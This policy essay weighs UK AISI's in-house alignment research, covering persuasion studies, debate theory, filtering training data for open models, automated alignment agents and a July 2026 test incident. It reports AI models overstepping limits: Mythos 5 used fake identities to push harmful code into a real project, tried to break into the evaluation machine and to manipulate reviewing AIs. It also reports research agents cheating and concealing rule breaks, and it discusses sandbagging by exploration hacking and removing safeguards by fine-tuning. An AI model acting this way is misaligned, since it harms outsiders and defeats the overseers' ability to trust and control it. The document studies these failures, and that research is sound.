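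The number of papers a problem needs depends on its importance and difficulty, so a count alone can't show whether ten are too few or 31 are enough.

### Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion by AI is only partly an alignment problem. People using chatbots to push their politics on others is misuse. But a misaligned model might also persuade its human overseers to trust it, and debate, an oversight method in which AI models argue opposing sides before a human judge, depends on the judge being able to resist a bad argument.

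AISI has studied political persuasion by AI on a scale that few others have attempted. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

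Larger models were more persuasive, as the researchers had expected they might be, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would shift a person's opinion most, and sent that reply. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point.

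The most effective instruction, to provide a lot of facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it also made the newer GPT-4o less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 62 percent of its claims as accurate under that instruction and 78 percent under the others. The falsehoods may not be why people were persuaded, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

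*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. After coaching, the debaters could match only a model restricted to messages of human length and speed. In a follow-up with participants five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

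Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had lied. This raises a concern about debate as a training method, because a judge like that would be easy to fool. But these participants had no opponent to point out the false claims, as a judge in a debate would.

Universities could have led this research, and to a large extent they did. Five of the first study's ten authors gave AISI as an affiliation, and two of those five were also at Oxford. The other five were at Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. The researchers used Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the British government pays for and the University of Bristol runs. The Leverhulme Trust, a charity, supported one of the lead authors.

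The participants were probably affordable too. If they were paid £2.50 each, which is a guess, they would have cost about £190,000. UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes a fund that gives academics and nonprofits grants of up to £200,000, so a single grant might have covered them.

Other academics were already running experiments on AI persuasion, and Anthropic had published its own measurements in 2024. A developer would have been less likely to publish this comparison, which showed that the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version but that the share of its claims rated accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had no obvious reason to publicize that result or to rank its models against xAI's.

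AISI therefore seems to have expanded and sped up research on a subject that others were already studying. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that universities would have done a study worth half as much. Then pq is 0.4, below the switching value of 0.7 in the earlier examples, so public involvement was worthwhile. But the result would be much the same if AISI had paid for the study without employing any of the researchers.

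### The theory behind debate

UK AISI's alignment team works much closer to the centre of the subject. Its research agenda, published in May 2025, starts from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Nobody can yet write one for a highly capable AI system, so the team writes sketches, which set out the argument a developer would eventually have to make and mark the parts that nobody knows how to support. It then tries to turn each gap into a problem that a specialist can work on without first learning the whole of alignment.

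In the sketch for debate, a developer has to defend four claims: that training has taught the models to play the debating game well, that the game rewards correct answers if the models play it well, that the models keep behaving the same way after release, and that being right most of the time is safe enough.

Neither claim is fully supported. A model might avoid certain moves during training, which researchers call exploration hacking, and so only appear to have learned the game. After release, it will also meet questions unlike those it trained on. The team thinks continued training could help with this, but not enough where a single dishonest answer would be dangerous.

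The obfuscated arguments problem, described earlier, undermines the claim that the game rewards correct answers. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 1,000-step argument that some software is secure. One step is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but if the judge has time to check only one step, the honest debater has a one in a thousand chance of picking the false one. A sound argument of 1,000 steps would look the same to the judge, who must therefore either accept such arguments and reward liars or reject them all and punish honest debaters whose case happens to be long.

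The team is working on a variant called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim where it thinks the estimate is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim. A dishonest prover that doesn't know where its own flaw is will struggle to show that the estimates are wrong. However, an honest prover has to judge probabilities accurately enough to know which claim to pursue. The method also needs arguments that still hold when an estimate shifts slightly. The team wants to weaken both requirements.

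The team hopes to prove an asymptotic guarantee that would cover all but a small fraction of the model's answers, provided that training had enough good data, time and network capacity. If that fraction is one in a thousand, a model that answers a million questions will get about 1,000 wrong. Few of these errors may matter if they fall at random, but a model able to choose where it fails could make all 1,000 on the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage.

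The guarantee also depends on the human judges. People may be systematically wrong about certain topics, and a debater could learn to steer towards those topics. The persuasion experiments suggest this is a realistic worry. The team wants a form of debate that detects when a few such mistakes by judges could change the outcome, and reports that it is uncertain.

None of the theory requires a government. A complexity theorist can work on it with a whiteboard. The team names other groups with similar aims, including the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's project to build an honest "Scientist AI". The number of teams that have taken grants from the Alignment Project suggests that outsiders will work on such problems if someone pays them.

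It is harder to say whether others would have done the work without AISI. The think tank's researchers judged debate too undeveloped to help with products already on sale, although their table could suggest that companies were already working on it, because it belongs to the most heavily published topic in their count. Guest and colleagues note that the original proposal for debate also improved accuracy at classifying images, so developers may well want the method once it works. They have much less reason to fund the years of theory needed first, which is close to the case Nelson described.

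The team says there are enough open problems to occupy ten times as many theorists, though this estimate is also a recruiting pitch. Besides providing money, AISI broke the argument for debate into parts and described them so that game theorists and cognitive scientists could recognise problems in their own fields. A company or nonprofit could have done this, but it would have gained little from preparing problems for other people to solve.

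### Safeguards for open models

A developer that releases a model's weights loses most of its control over the model. It can no longer monitor conversations, restrict who has access or withdraw a faulty version. Anyone with the right equipment can train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Researchers tried to build safeguards that would survive this, but attackers could generally undo them within a few hundred steps of extra training.

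In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They flagged every document in a large collection of text that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, which was about 8 percent of the documents. In one version they removed everything flagged, and in another they also used a small classifier, late in training, to put harmless documents back. The two-stage filter took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered text.

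To test the models safely, the researchers used multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, so they removed questions that models could answer without reading them. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on this biology and about as well on everything else. They resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

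The protection doesn't stop a filtered model from using an answer in a passage it is given, as a search tool might do. A different safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous material, prevented that, but nothing the researchers tried withstood both attacks at once. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined attacker could easily continue for longer. The researchers think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing time.

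The method may also do little for alignment in the narrower sense. Other teams that filtered out toxic text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies. If they are right, a developer could not make a model honest by removing every lie from its training data.

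A nonprofit could have done this research. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, had the original idea, and her colleague Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and training. Stephen Casper of AISI led the attacks and the comparison with other safeguards. Seven of the ten authors listed AISI as an affiliation. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, donated processors to EleutherAI for developing the filters, and the attacks ran on a publicly funded British computer.

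Companies had probably done something similar. Several developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it or how they judged the result. Academics had published on the idea, but with smaller models. The closest earlier study used models of up to 500 million parameters and attacked them for no more than 500 steps. Nobody had produced a detailed public test at a larger scale, with models that other people could download and attack.

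EleutherAI might well have published a version without AISI, since it had the idea, the skills and some of the computers. The filter would have been just as good, but people would have had less reason to trust it without such a serious attempt to break it. That attempt was most of AISI's contribution, and AISI may have had a comparative advantage there because its staff specialise in attacking safeguards.

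### Why the state should be the one to act

In each of these cases, people outside government had the ideas, the skills or both. This again raises the main objection to relying on neglect as an argument, which is that neglect gives a government a reason to fund research but not to employ the researchers.

Geoffrey Irving, for example, who helped invent debate and advised on the open-weight study, has left AISI for his own nonprofit. In *Reflections on AISI* he gives family reasons for moving back to California, so his departure doesn't show that AISI was a bad place for such work. But he evidently believes he can continue it outside government. He plans to back several approaches to alignment because he doesn't think any of them is very likely to succeed. Funders who agree with him can now support his nonprofit.

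The state's advantage in scale is mostly money and computers, and it can give both to others. A defender of AISI could cite the persuasion experiments, which needed tens of thousands of people and the means to run some very large models, as work on a scale that only a state can manage. But the University of Bristol already runs the computer that the researchers used.

A state might also study a question for longer than a student or a researcher on a three-year grant can. AISI's researchers began the persuasion experiments in December 2024 and were still contacting participants in September 2026. But governments may not always be so patient. The American centre has had three names in three years and has stopped reporting on the models it tests, and AISI has said that another round of the Alignment Project was unlikely in 2026. Charities can also support research over long periods, as the Leverhulme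 Trust has since 1925.

The last reply is that public bodies are more accountable. Members of Parliament can ask a minister why AISI studies one risk and ignores another, whereas a company answers to its shareholders and a charity to its trustees. This is a good reason for public bodies to help decide which questions matter, but a weaker reason for them to run the experiments. For research on persuasion, it may even be a reason for them not to. For five months, researchers from a government institute and their academic colleagues had chatbots try to change the political opinions of 77,000 British adults on subjects that included immigration and tax. Participants consented, the issues were politically balanced, and ethics committees at Oxford and MIT and a board at AISI approved the research. But when the researchers followed up some of the participants a month later, more than a third of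 the effect remained. Many people would be happier if a university did this alone. Governments are also among the likely users of persuasive AI, and one that used it on its own citizens would be a poor choice to investigate the practice.

A better argument for keeping some researchers inside the state is that officials need them to tell which questions are neglected. Publication counts are too crude to show this, as debate's place in the think tank's table illustrates. Without their own experts, officials would have to ask developers, who may prefer that some questions go unasked, or academics, who hope for a grant. People have to understand the research well to write a safety case sketch or judge whether a proposed proof would fill one of its gaps, and they are unlikely to keep that understanding for long if they never do any research themselves. This justifies employing a team that does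 enough research to choose problems and judge the answers, but not doing most of the work in-house when a university or nonprofit would accept the money to do it.

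## The charge that government teams duplicate others with fewer resources

Even a small government research team employs people who could work elsewhere. A critic could therefore go beyond preferring grants and argue that governments' own alignment research adds almost nothing or even sets the field back.

The argument would be roughly that researchers at a government AI institute study the same questions as researchers at companies and universities, with the same methods. They have less money, less computing power and poorer access to models than developers do, so their results come later or are weaker. Without the institute, most of them would be doing similar work somewhere better equipped. Taxpayers would therefore be paying for inferior copies of studies that would have happened anyway, and the field would lose the work these researchers would have done with better equipment. In the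 formula for net addition, pq is close to one, meaning that others would deliver nearly all of the value, and D, the displaced work, is large.

No one seems to have published this argument as a whole. Its parts come from people who were mostly discussing something else, and several of those people support government institutes.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* raises the concern that institutes may repeat the work of the United Nations, standards bodies and each other, though not that of companies. In 2024 each institute mainly ran general evaluations that had little to do with its own country, so each new institute could be expected to add less than the last. The paper suggests that institutes specialise. Britain and Canada, which have many AI experts, could concentrate on research, while Japan and the Netherlands, which are important to the chip supply, could work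 on the governance of computing power. Japan's institute had already announced that it would do no research and development.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers an international "AI Safety Project" for technical safety research. It leaves open whether such a project would be the best way to make progress, because the project might lack access to models and would have to share a limited number of experts with the leading developers. The argument also draws on Geoffrey Irving's former view that most safety research fitted better inside a company.

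*On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay from early 2025, argues that abolishing the institute would itself lead to duplication. It calls measuring catastrophic risks "obviously a government function" and concludes that an administration that abolished the institute would have to build the same thing again. The essay calls for more funding for testing, but does not discuss whether government staff should also look for remedies.

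### How large the gap is

In May 2026 AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The Star. Its American counterpart, CAISI (now CAISSI), gets $10 million a year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts that at about one eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies that AISI's budget is around $80 million (£60 million) a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October. How much this adds to the annual budget depends on how many years it has to last.

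CAISI's position is much worse. It also had $10 million for 2024–25, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a briefing from the European think tank CFG, so inflation has reduced the real value of its budget while the models it tests have become far more capable. At a guessed $250,000 a year per employee, the money would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. The centre has also lost two directors in 2026, one within days of his appointment.

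Developers publish no comparable budgets for alignment research, but they spend far more overall. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and training, around 60 times AISI's current total annual spending. OpenAI has grown a great deal since. AISI's researchers can use the Isambard-AI supercomputer, which has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, but they share it with scientists from across Britain. By 2025, xAI had about 200,000 chips in its own Colossus cluster in Memphis.

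The gap in pay is also large. AISI's staff, apart from its senior leaders, earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000. The Star reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who gave up $2 million a year to join would have taken a pay cut of about 90 percent.

These totals exaggerate the gap in alignment research, because developers spend most of their money on making models more capable and serving customers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share. If a developer with $5 billion of research computing gave 1 percent of it to alignment, its alignment researchers would have $50 million of computing, less than AISI's whole budget. But alignment is also a small part of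 AISI's work, so the developers probably still have a large lead.

AISI should also be compared with whoever would otherwise do the study, which may be a university group rather than a company. Stanford HAI (2024), a research institute at Stanford University, noted that American AI companies had attracted more than $300 billion of private investment since 2013, while funding at many universities had fallen in real terms. A decade after the financial crisis, American states were spending an average of 16 percent less on higher education. AISI is well funded compared with a typical university group. If having fewer resources than OpenAI were reason enough to stop, nearly every academic in the field would have to stop too.

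### What the gap rules out

The gap matters most for the work that Irving still thinks companies do best, such as full-scale reinforcement learning.

Suppose researchers suspect that rewarding a leading model for finishing its tasks also teaches it to hide its mistakes. To test this, they would train the model once with the suspect tasks and once without them, then repeat both runs in case the difference was due to chance. If each run cost $20 million (an invented figure) and they ran each version three times, the experiment would cost $120 million, or a year and a half of AISI's budget. A developer could do it for less, because it has to train the model anyway and would pay only for the extra runs.

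Researchers with less money can run the same experiment on a small model, as AISI's staff and their colleagues did in the study of filtered training data. This works when the small model already shows the behaviour they want to study. But if the model is too weak to plan a deception, they cannot use it to find out whether a certain kind of training teaches models to deceive.

Plenty of alignment research requires neither full-scale training nor a developer's permission. Theorists working on debate need time more than computing power. Experiments on how people respond to models require participants, and AISI could afford to recruit tens of thousands of them. Researchers can also download open models and inspect their internals as closely as they like.

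Open models are closer to the leading closed ones than they used to be, at least in cyber skills, the only area measured here. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A researcher with no access to any company can therefore study the internals of a model that is about half a year behind on these tasks. But a flaw in a closed model may come from the way its developer trained it, so an equally capable model from another company may not have the same flaw.

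A government team that can afford such work isn't necessarily the right team to do it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* suggests that academia might be particularly well suited to interpreting models' internals. Open models help academics as much as they help AISI.

The claim that government results come later or are weaker is false for some work. The Star reports that AISI's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and recently needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. They released their findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. Some developers told CFG in 2024 that they worked with AISI because it did the best work, though this is anecdotal. These examples all concern testing, mostly for misuse, and they show that a small team can be excellent at attacking what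 a much larger one has built. They are weaker evidence of whether it can find a remedy.

The critic's claim that government teams do the same work as companies is also in some tension with the claim that they have far fewer resources. A team that cannot afford the companies' most expensive experiments has to choose different questions or methods. AISI's early control research, for example, had to simulate its defences. A shortage of resources can make research worse, but it also makes exact duplication less likely.

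Debate is a better example for the critic, because two companies worked on it before AISI did. AISI's theorists have moved well beyond the original proposal, but perhaps a company's theorists would have done the same.

### Where the researchers would have been

The most damaging part of the charge is displacement, because it could make a good study worse than no study. Economists have looked for displacement in other fields.

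Most research spending goes to pay, and the number of scientists changes slowly, so when a government spends more on research, some of the money goes to higher pay for existing scientists. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Austan Goolsbee (1998) compared federal research spending in the United States with the incomes of scientists and engineers. He found that spending raised their pay significantly, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what public research money achieves could be 30 to 50 percent too high. At the upper end, a programme that officials believed had bought 150 units of research would have bought 100. Companies that received no public money also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research.

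AISI is unlikely to have this effect on pay because it employs only about 100 people, and companies offer some of them ten times what it pays. The Alignment Project's grants could raise pay a little in a few university departments, but they are too small to change what OpenAI has to pay researchers.

However, low pay does not prevent displacement. If a researcher leaves a developer's safety team for AISI, the developer still loses her work. She has given up a lot of money for the job that an outside critic considers less useful, which suggests that she expects it to be more useful, and she knows both jobs better than the critic does. She may be wrong, or she may value independence or public service more than her effect on the field.

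Goolsbee's result also depends on how slowly the supply of researchers grows. Training a physicist takes most of a decade, but researchers in machine learning, a much larger field than alignment, can move into alignment within months. AISI's theorists are also trying to recruit mathematicians and economists. If AISI hires a programmer who would otherwise have improved a company's advertising, it takes no one away from alignment research elsewhere.

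Experienced research leaders are much scarcer, and their supply may be as inflexible as that of Goolsbee's physicists. According to CFG, the UK institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading developers by its first progress report, 81 days after its founding. Developers are most likely to miss people like these. But some of AISI's staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave. Developers or nonprofits will then get them back with new experience, along with juniors they trained.

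In *Is public R&D a complement or substitute for private R&D?* (2000), Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of statistical studies on whether public research money replaces private research money. Of the 33 results, 11 showed that it did, including 9 of the 19 from studies of individual firms but only 2 of the 14 from studies of whole industries or countries.

David, Hall and Toole did not think this settled the question. Many of the studies did not account for how governments choose whom to support. If officials pick firms that were about to spend more on research anyway, public money will appear to have caused the increase. The better results for whole industries may partly reflect knowledge spreading between firms. But Goolsbee's effect could produce the same pattern, since companies that must pay their scientists more will report higher research spending even if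 they do no more research.

Most of those studies examined grants and contracts that paid companies to do research, whereas AISI does the research itself and pays OpenAI nothing. The nearest equivalent would be a developer that cut back its own testing because AISI tested its models for free. A developer could also do more safety work after AISI embarrassed it. The Star quotes the head of AISI's red team saying that companies try to fix the problems the team finds and report back. That is some evidence that public and private work reinforce each other, though it comes from AISI and concerns safeguards against misuse.

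So neither paper can give a value of D for AISI. An invented example shows what D depends on. Suppose AISI hires ten researchers, who each produce one unit of alignment research a year. Four of them came from developers' safety teams, where better equipment let them produce two units each, and the other six had never worked on alignment. The developers fill two of the four vacancies with equally good people from product teams, so they lose four units. AISI gains ten, which leaves the field six units better off. If eight had come from safety teams and the developers had still filled only two vacancies, they would have lost 12 units and the field would be two units worse off.

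Whether the charge of displacement is right depends mostly on where the staff came from and whether anyone replaced them in their previous jobs. AISI could answer much of it by publishing, without names, its researchers' previous jobs and the jobs they turned down. At present the evidence is a description in The Star of staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Those from intelligence agencies had probably never done alignment research, and those from technology companies might have been working on almost anything.

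### Unique value or a different strategy

In their November 2026 article, Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri call AISI highly effective. But they think that it faces growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits, and that it must not overstretch its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset. They want AISI to work where it can "add unique value", and say it should avoid, for example, becoming a research funder.

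That advice makes more sense as a point about AISI's staff than about grants, so it may not conflict with the case for grants made above. A researcher who spends a month reading proposals cannot spend that month on research. A different public body could hold the budget. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest something like this themselves for ways of verifying claims about AI systems and tracing what agents do. AISI would develop the research agenda with the research funder ARIA, help set priorities, and lend its technical teams.

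Their other examples of unique value are only loosely connected to alignment research. They think AISI could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower, and that its free testing software, Inspect, could become the industry standard. Applied strictly, their test might rule out AISI's work on the theory of debate, since a nonprofit could do it.

Irving would presumably disagree, given his view in *Reflections on AISI* that companies' safety teams cover only a narrow range of strategies. If he is right, AISI's work can be valuable without being unique to governments, as long as it differs from what the companies are doing.

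Trying a different strategy could outweigh a large difference in resources, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the developers' favourite strategy has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem, and that if it fails for one developer, it fails for all of them. Another rich team working on the same strategy might raise the chance of success from 30 to 32 percent. A poorer team with an unrelated strategy that has only a 10 percent chance of working would raise it from 30 to 37 percent.

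The calculation assumes that the second strategy is unrelated to the first, and debate may not be, because it has a history at two companies. Irving also has a stake in the argument, since he is founding a nonprofit on the premise that independent research matters. But the companies' publications give him some support. The count described earlier included no papers on control or on interactions between AI systems.

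Irving's argument is more useful for deciding whether a line of research should exist, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri's for deciding what AISI's own staff should do once somebody else is willing to do the rest. Few organisations outside companies can pay for a team of theorists for several years, so AISI has reason to keep its own team for now.

### If research labour becomes cheap

The argument about displacement depends on skilled researchers being scarce. AI agents that do research themselves could change that, and already have for some alignment work.

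Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small language models with two to seven billion parameters. The faults included deception, flattery and making things up. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and train the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program then scored the model on several public tests of the fault and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

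The scoring made it hard for a method to succeed by doing well on only one test. Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the distance to a perfect score each method covered on each test. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. They also kept one test hidden from the agents.

The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, their top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea improved every test while leaving the model's general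 abilities intact. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not see how their ideas performed and try again, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and renting their processors might double that. AISI could run five agents day and night for a year for the top salary of one of its ordinary researchers.

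This helps poorer teams, because the number of ideas a team can try depends less on its payroll. It also reduces D, since a study that needs few people takes few away from other work. But it makes the charge of duplication more serious. If anyone with a few thousand dollars can reduce a well-measured fault over a weekend, somebody else almost certainly will, so p is close to one. In this case, a developer's researchers have already done it and published their code. An AISI team that spent a year improving scores on public tests of deception would add very little.

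When labour is cheap, other inputs such as computing power become more important. Agents can propose methods faster than processors can test them, so the number of chips limits the number of experiments. Half an hour on one processor is enough to test a method on a model with two billion parameters, but far too little for a leading model. When Chen and colleagues moved up to open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, they ran 12 agents on each for a week. A developer with far more chips than AISI can run far more experiments, so the gap in computing power may matter more than it did when both were short of staff.

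Access also becomes more valuable. In another experiment, an agent trained an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the trained model scored nearly as well as the released one on the same ten faults. The experiment needed very little labour or data, but nobody could have done it without Anthropic's unfinished model. A government that could demand such a model could do work that others could not do without one, however many agents they had.

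The last scarce input is judgement. The agents succeeded on faults that people had already learned to measure. When Chen and colleagues let them work towards only one test, the improvement did not generalise, so somebody had to choose a varied set of tests first. The researchers also detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 records of the agents' work (about 38) and excluded those records. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others concealed that they had broken a rule.

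Much alignment research has no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. This could happen even if the agents were not treacherous. Suppose an agent produced a proof that debate makes models honest, and software confirmed every step. Somebody would still have to decide whether the proof's assumptions about human judges and training were true of a real model, and an agent could make a plausible mistake in that judgment that no proof checker would catch.

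Making such decisions well takes years of experience, so cheap AI agents may do little to relieve the shortage of senior researchers, and could worsen it by giving them much more work to check. AISI would then have to offer government salaries while competing with developers for the researchers those companies most need to keep.

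## When a second study of the same question adds knowledge

A government study can add knowledge even after a developer has answered the same question, because people often miss faults in their own work and a company that sells a model has a reason to want good news about it. The charge of duplication and the formula for net addition both rest on the assumption that such a study adds nothing. Independent repetition is a second study of the same question by people who do not share the first team's interests or sources of error. The more the two teams differ in these ways, the more the second study adds.

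### What a second test is worth

Suppose we are 70 percent confident, before any testing, that a model is safe. Its developer's test passes 95 percent of safe models but also 60 percent of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 700 would be safe, and 665 of those would pass. Of the 300 unsafe models, 180 would pass. So if we know only that a model passed, our confidence should rise to 665 out of 845, or about 79 percent.

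Now a second team tests the 845 models that passed. If its test has the same error rates as the first but its errors are independent, about 632 safe models and 108 unsafe ones will pass again, and our confidence that a model passing both tests is safe rises to about 85 percent. If the second test is stricter and passes only 20 percent of the unsafe models, or 36 of them, that confidence rises to about 95 percent. But if the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, all 845 models pass again and our confidence doesn't change.

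| Second test | Confidence if the model passes | Confidence if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shares all the first test's errors | 79 percent | (never happens) |
| Same error rates, independent errors | 85 percent | 32 percent |
| Passes only 20 percent of unsafe models, independent errors | 95 percent | 19 percent |

Much of a second test's value comes from the chance that the model will fail it. A company that would release a model at 79 percent confidence would also release it at 85, so a second pass wouldn't change its decision, but a failure might. About one in eight of the models that passed the first test would fail an independent test with the same error rates, and about one in five would fail the stricter one.

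How strict the tests are can matter more than how many teams run them. Passing three independent tests of the original kind would raise confidence to about 90 percent, which is less than passing the original test and one strict test would.

Most real tests share some errors, for example because both teams use the same software. If the second test passed 80 percent of the unsafe models that had passed the first, instead of 60 percent, a model's passing the second test would raise confidence that it is safe to only about 81 percent.

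Conflicts of interest can weaken the evidence in a similar way, even when the test is sound. A developer might rerun the original test whenever its model fails and report only the better result. If chance decides which unsafe models pass each time, 84 percent of them will now pass at least once. A reported pass would then raise our confidence only to about 73 percent. An outside team with no product to sell has less reason to do this, although it may prefer a dramatic result for its own reasons.

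### Two analyses of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026 UK AISI tested the cyber skills of seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under permissive conditions to find out what misuse is possible.

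In 9 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not, and AISI found no real harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions across all the models, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

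Anthropic had trained the model, so it would look better if the test were to blame. AISI had connected the model to the internet, and the instructions for some of its exercises mistakenly barred the models from the part of the network they needed for the intended solution, so it had an interest in blaming the model. Because these interests conflict, the points on which the two organisations agree are more credible.

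AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. AISI's was *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic's was *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

AISI's researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed the maintainer was fictional. During the run, it had called its targets "personas". A long run produces more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. They also asked it directly whether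 an attack would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. If a mistaken belief fully explained the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them.

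The researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was part of the exercise. One was that the exercise must be solvable, so the only route the model had found must be the intended one. Another was that the computers gave the date as 2026, which Mythos 5 took as a sign of an invented world, although the date was correct. All of these arguments supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 also gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion helped it finish a task, but they did not have the training records to check.

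Finally, they ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was unusual. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Mythos 5.1 did so once in 300 runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

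Anthropic's staff examined the worst run and the eight others in which Mythos 5 exceeded its task. According to XenoSpectrum, they found that in six of those eight the model tried to get into the computer running the evaluation, and in five it tried to manipulate AI systems that might review its code. They judged the worst run about as serious as an earlier incident in Anthropic's own testing, though it strayed slightly less from the task because the model tried permitted methods first.

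In an August statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely.

| | Järviniemi and colleagues (AISI) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did Mythos 5 attack, and do other models do the same? | What does its conduct reveal about its alignment? |
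| Access | Unredacted transcripts and the full reasoning of two companies' models, but no training records | Unredacted transcripts, and training records that AISI lacked |
| Method | Replays with edited evidence, direct questions and 100 simulated scenarios | Close study of nine runs and a comparison with other models |
| Shared finding | Mythos 5 behaved worst, and newer Claude models did much better | The same |
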